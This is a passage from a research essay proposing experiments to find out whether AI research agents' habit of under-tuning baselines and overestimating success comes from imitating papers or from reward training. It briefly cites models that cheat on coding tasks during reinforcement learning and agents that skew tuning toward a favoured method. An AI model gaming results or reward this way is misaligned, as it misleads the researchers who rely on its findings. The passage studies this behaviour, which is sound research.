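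The main confound is that each training stage changes several things at once. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point about its own comparisons of released checkpoints, which it calls observational. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the demonstrations used to train Olmo 3's reasoning version included about 2.3 million written by two other post-trained models. If those models had learned a habit from rewards, Olmo 3 could have learned it by imitation. The Olmo team also released versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which allow a cleaner comparison. These versions were rewarded for tasks such as mathematics and code, so they could reveal a side effect of reward training but not the effect of rewarding research results.

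Of the studies that compare training stages, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) comes closest to research practice. It measured how well Olmo 3, when judging sources, told coherent methods from incoherent ones and genuine statistics from fabricated ones. The model's score on methods was 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.39 after preference training and 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning. Its score on statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06. Reinforcement learning improved one kind of judgement in this test and barely changed the other, which is a reason not to assume that it harms research habits in general.

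### Papers crossed with reward

The most direct test would change the papers and the reward separately. Researchers would continue training copies of one pretrained model, some on papers with strong baselines and others on papers with weak ones. They would then train each version on research tasks with one of two rewards. The first reward is the new method's margin over a baseline that the agent runs. For the second, a grader reruns both methods with equal tuning and rewards the agent if its conclusion matches the result, including a conclusion of no reliable difference.

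All four kinds of agent would then do the same new research tasks with the same neutral request. To decide whether a baseline is under-tuned, researchers would tune it thoroughly themselves and see how much it improves. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing papers, gives an example of what they would count. An agent's version of a baseline scored 54.21%, against 61.4% in the original paper. The agent noted the gap but kept building on its own version.

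Let $p$ be the share of runs with an under-tuned baseline. The first subscript gives the papers (S for strong baselines, W for weak) and the second gives the reward (C for correct claims, M for margin). The experiment yields two main effects and an interaction:

$$\text{papers}=\frac{p_{WC}+p_{WM}}{2}-\frac{p_{SC}+p_{SM}}{2},\qquad \text{reward}=\frac{p_{SM}+p_{WM}}{2}-\frac{p_{SC}+p_{WC}}{2},$$

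$$\text{interaction}=(p_{WM}-p_{SM})-(p_{WC}-p_{SC}).$$

The interaction measures how much larger the papers' effect is when the reward is the margin. **All the numbers in this table are invented** to show the results that different causes would produce.

| Cause | Strong papers, correct claims | Weak papers, correct claims | Strong papers, margin | Weak papers, margin | Papers effect | Reward effect | Interaction |
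|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward alone | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Both, acting separately | 20% | 45% | 45% | 70% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Both, each strengthening the other | 20% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Both, only in combination | 20% | 20% | 20% | 70% | 25 | 25 | 50 |

In a hypothetical case where each cause strengthens the other, weak-baseline papers raise the rate from 40% to 70% under the margin reward and from 20% to 30% under the other reward, an average effect of 20 points. The margin reward adds 20 points after strong-baseline papers and 40 after weak-baseline ones, an average of 30. The interaction is the difference between the papers' effects under the two rewards, 30 − 10 = 20 points.

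In every row, agents that read weak papers and were rewarded for the margin have the same rate, 70%. If today's agents have that history, no one can identify the cause by counting their faults, however many papers they check. The right remedy also depends on how the two causes interact. If they act separately, fixing only the papers or only the reward lowers the rate to 45%. If they have an effect only in combination, fixing either one lowers it to 20%.

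Pretraining and reinforcement learning plausibly interact, because reinforcement learning can strengthen one habit from pretraining and suppress others. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mixtures of mathematics datasets, each with a recognisable answer format, and then rewarded correct answers. The models soon wrote almost everything in one format. In one comparison, a model that had seen one dataset four times in pretraining ended up using a competing format, while a model that had seen it eight times ended up using that dataset's format, even though that format was less accurate. Both models were trained with the same reward, so the pretraining data determined which habit the reward strengthened.

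More exposure may not always produce a larger effect. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included some difficult problems but not many. An experiment that compared only two mixtures of papers could miss such a peak. Zhao and colleagues found that models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters preferred different formats after the same pretraining, so results from small models may not hold for the large ones used to run experiments.

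In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a similar two-by-two design to study 32 cognitive biases, such as answering differently when the same choice is reworded. They trained two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The instruction data consisted of demonstrations, not a reward, so the experiment compared two sources of imitation.

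The hardest part of the papers experiment would be making the two sets of papers comparable. Authors who tune baselines carefully probably write better papers in other ways, and strong baselines leave smaller gains to report. A model trained on the papers with strong baselines might learn that gains are small without learning to tune baselines. Creating both sets by editing the same papers would remove the differences between authors. To test the effect of small gains alone, researchers could add a third set that keeps the small gains but leaves out how the authors tuned their baselines.

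### How many runs, and how many trained models

Suppose 60% of runs have an under-tuned baseline in one arm of an experiment and 40% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6)}{(0.6-0.4)^2}\approx 95$$

independent runs. Interactions need more. In the invented example where each cause strengthens the other, the papers effect and the interaction are both 20 points, but detecting the first takes about 41 runs in each of the four arms and the second about 161. The interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice as large.

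These numbers apply to independent runs, and 95 runs from one trained model don't count as 95 separate trainings. Those runs can show that this model behaves differently from another, but not that the reward caused the difference, because two models can behave differently after identical training. Comparing two cities by polling 95 pupils from one school in each has the same weakness.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs of reinforcement learning on coding problems and noted when the model began to cheat in at least half of its attempts. This point varied even between runs with the same recipe. The median of five runs differed from the median of five other runs by about 24% on average.

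With $m$ trained models per arm and $k$ runs from each, the variance of an arm's average is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)}{mk},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true fault rate between repeated trainings. If $\tau$ is 10 points (an invented value), one trained model per arm gives the difference between the arms a standard error of at least 14 points, even with a million runs. A true difference of 20 points would then often look like chance. With 20 runs from each model, researchers would need about nine trained models per arm. Because a main effect in the two-by-two design uses all four arms, five models in each would do, or 20 altogether. An interaction of the same size would take about 72.

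### Fields that report failures differently

Researchers could also compare the same trained model's predictions across fields with different reporting habits. If imitation causes the optimism, the model should overestimate success most in fields where researchers leave more failures unreported. If the optimism is a general habit learned from rewards, the error should be similar in every field.

Lee suggests doing this across branches of medicine by comparing the share of positive results in published papers with the share of successes in trial registries, which also record failures. If imitation matters, models should make larger prediction errors in fields where the gap is wider. Chauhan's rough estimates put drug discovery first, psychology second and cancer biology third. Three fields are too few, though, because a model's errors would match that order by chance one time in six.

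Two differences between fields could produce a false match. Success may be harder to predict in some fields, so the test has to compare each prediction with the true success rate in its own field. Developers also reward models much more for mathematics and code than for medicine, so reward may differ between fields even within one model.

### The clinical-trial test

Lee's main proposal, from April 2026, is to test several models in a single field, using 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The models would be given only what was known at the start of each trial, including the drug, disease, phase and design, and would estimate its chance of success. Lee expects them to give high probabilities to trials that failed.

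A second experiment would add records of related trials to the prompt. One group of models would get only successes, another only failures, another both, and another both with each failure's cause explained. The experiment would show how retrieved papers affect a model, separately from what it learned in training. Lee predicts that giving models only successes would make their forecasts worse than giving them no records.

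The main experiment should compare the models' average forecast with the actual success rate. Giving some chance of success to trials that later fail isn't enough to show bias, because any uncertain forecaster does that. Lee's overall score, the AUC, wouldn't show it either. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so raising every forecast by ten points wouldn't change it. If the average forecast did turn out too high, researchers would also need to test models from before post-training to tell whether the cause was imitation of the training text or reward during post-training. Well-calibrated forecasts would also be weak evidence about machine learning, because the high failure rate of new drugs is itself widely published.

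Nobody seems to have run this exact test. In the closest one, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The models' average forecasts were between 66% and 71%, and 75% of the trials were completed, so the models were too pessimistic. But a completed trial can show that a drug doesn't work, and only 16% of the stopped trials in the wider dataset were reported as stopped for lack of efficacy or futility. The result is evidence against general optimism about trials but doesn't test Lee's claim about success.

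Fezzi also found two problems that would affect the proposed version. The registry replaces a trial's planned enrolment with the number of patients who joined, which reveals many of the trials that stopped early. The models had also seen many of the trials in training. Given only the design, they produced the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them. GPT-5.5's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, on 136 trials whose status became final after its training data ended, although those trials may also have been harder to predict. A sound test would need trials whose results appeared after training.

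Other forecasting studies don't show a consistent bias towards success. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and compared five models' predictions with the results. All five underestimated the size of the effects, both helpful and harmful. When a change improved results by two standard deviations, the best model predicted an improvement of about 1.2. By contrast, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which models simulating human participants often showed larger effects than real people, and sometimes showed significant effects where the original study had found none.

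A model can also be too optimistic about its own work without being too optimistic about science in general. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to solve each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its average estimate was 62%, and it solved 10%. Asking a model to predict the results of other people's trials would not reveal this overconfidence, which seems more relevant when an agent is judging whether its new method will outperform the baselines.

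### Two methods and a random label

The easiest test to run needs no training. Researchers would choose two methods that perform equally well after equal tuning, label one "ours" at random, and randomly choose which method must win for the agent to earn points. In half of the runs, the method labelled "ours" would not be the one that earns points. Researchers would count how many configurations the agent tries for each method.

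If an agent with 20 runs gives 14 to whichever method is labelled "ours", regardless of the payoff, it is following the pattern in papers, where authors work hardest on their own method. If the 14 runs follow the payoff, the agent is responding to incentives. An agent that lacks skill or time might divide its runs unequally, but the split shouldn't follow either the label or the payoff. Randomisation also rules out the explanation that one method really needed more tuning, which is hard to judge in ordinary projects. The experiment should use many pairs of methods, because repeated runs on one pair reveal little about other pairs.

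Calling a method "ours" introduces a confound, because the user probably hopes it wins and a model trained to please may respond to that hope. Researchers could add a condition in which the user says the method is theirs but they want to know which method is better. If the agent then stops giving the user's method extra tuning, it was responding to an implied request.

The payoff has a different problem, because a model may not use the scores it sees. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) gave models earlier attempts at a task with their scores and sometimes reversed the scores. In a simulated science task, true and reversed numbers led to indistinguishable results. When words such as "failure" and "success" replaced the numbers, reversing them led to worse results. An agent that ignores a numerical payoff might therefore follow one described in words. Even a clear response to the payoff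 would not show which stage of training taught the agent to follow incentives.

Luo and colleagues used similar logic when they reversed test scores to study how a scaffold chooses among finished attempts. Bansal and colleagues also checked whether models were more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, and found no sign that they were. But they didn't assign ownership at random, and they measured predictions rather than effort. An agent could judge two methods fairly and still spend most of its time on its own method.

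### Tracing the habit to documents

Because Olmo's training data is open, researchers can search it directly for the source of a model's habit. The simplest tool, described in *OLMoTrace* (2025), finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. It is better at tracing phrases than decisions. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it on a model's answers to moral questions, 86% of the matching text was in the reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. A model's choice to run AdamW only once may have no distinctive wording to match.

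*Influence functions* estimate how a model's output would change if one training document counted for slightly less. For a document $z$ and an output $q$, the estimate is

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error, $\nabla L$ is the direction of weight change that increases the error fastest, and $H$ describes how the error curves around the trained weights. A document gets a high score if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely.

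To study baselines, researchers could write two experiment plans that are identical except that one tunes both the proposed method and the baseline, while the other leaves the baseline at its default settings. Subtracting each training document's influence score on one plan from its score on the other would cancel much of the influence that comes from what the plans share, such as their topic. The documents with the largest differences would be candidate sources of the habit of leaving baselines untuned.

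The scores alone aren't enough. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical feature, so they knew where each model had learned it. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or feature. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores poorly matched the effects of changing the data. A paper on optimizers could therefore score highly because it discusses AdamW, even if its authors tuned AdamW well.

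A convincing version would remove the documents and retrain the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't directly contain it, about 2.5% of the training text. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed similar sentences chosen at random. They repeated the experiment with five separately trained models and treated each model as one observation, so the smallest possible p-value in their test was 1/32, however many sentences they scored.

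Dai and colleagues' models had about 67 million weights. Models that small can't plan useful experiments, so the same test for baselines would take far more compute. The test also covers only one of the two hypotheses, because the released documents don't include the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. If removing suspicious papers left the habit unchanged, the cause could be reward or the combined small effects of thousands of ordinary papers.

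### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking an agent why it ran the baseline only once would be quicker, but its answer might not reveal the cause. It might say that time was short or that default settings are standard. Authors give the same reasons in papers, so the answer could be true or could be more imitation. Training that rewards plausible explanations could also produce it. The model also has no record of which documents or rewards changed its weights.

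Models can be wrong about even simpler facts about their training. In Fezzi's study, every model answered that it recognised between 89% and 99% of the trials, far more than it could identify by number. The models may have learned about some trials without being able to recall their numbers, but answering yes almost every time is weak evidence of what they retained. Similarly, Jose and Stastny's model defended its new opinion of reward hacking but did not behave accordingly.

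*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help predict what they will do in other cases, and that Olmo 3's explanations became more predictive during post-training. But an explanation that predicts a habit need not identify its cause. If an agent says that it always tunes the new method first, that may correctly predict what it will do in its next project, whether the habit came from papers or from rewards.

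Researchers can still test an agent's stated reason. If the agent cites a lack of time, they can double its time limit and see whether the baseline gets a fair share of the tuning. If it says that it followed standard practice, they can tell it that the standard in this field is equal tuning. If the agent then gives a different reason but divides the tuning the same way, the first reason was not the cause.
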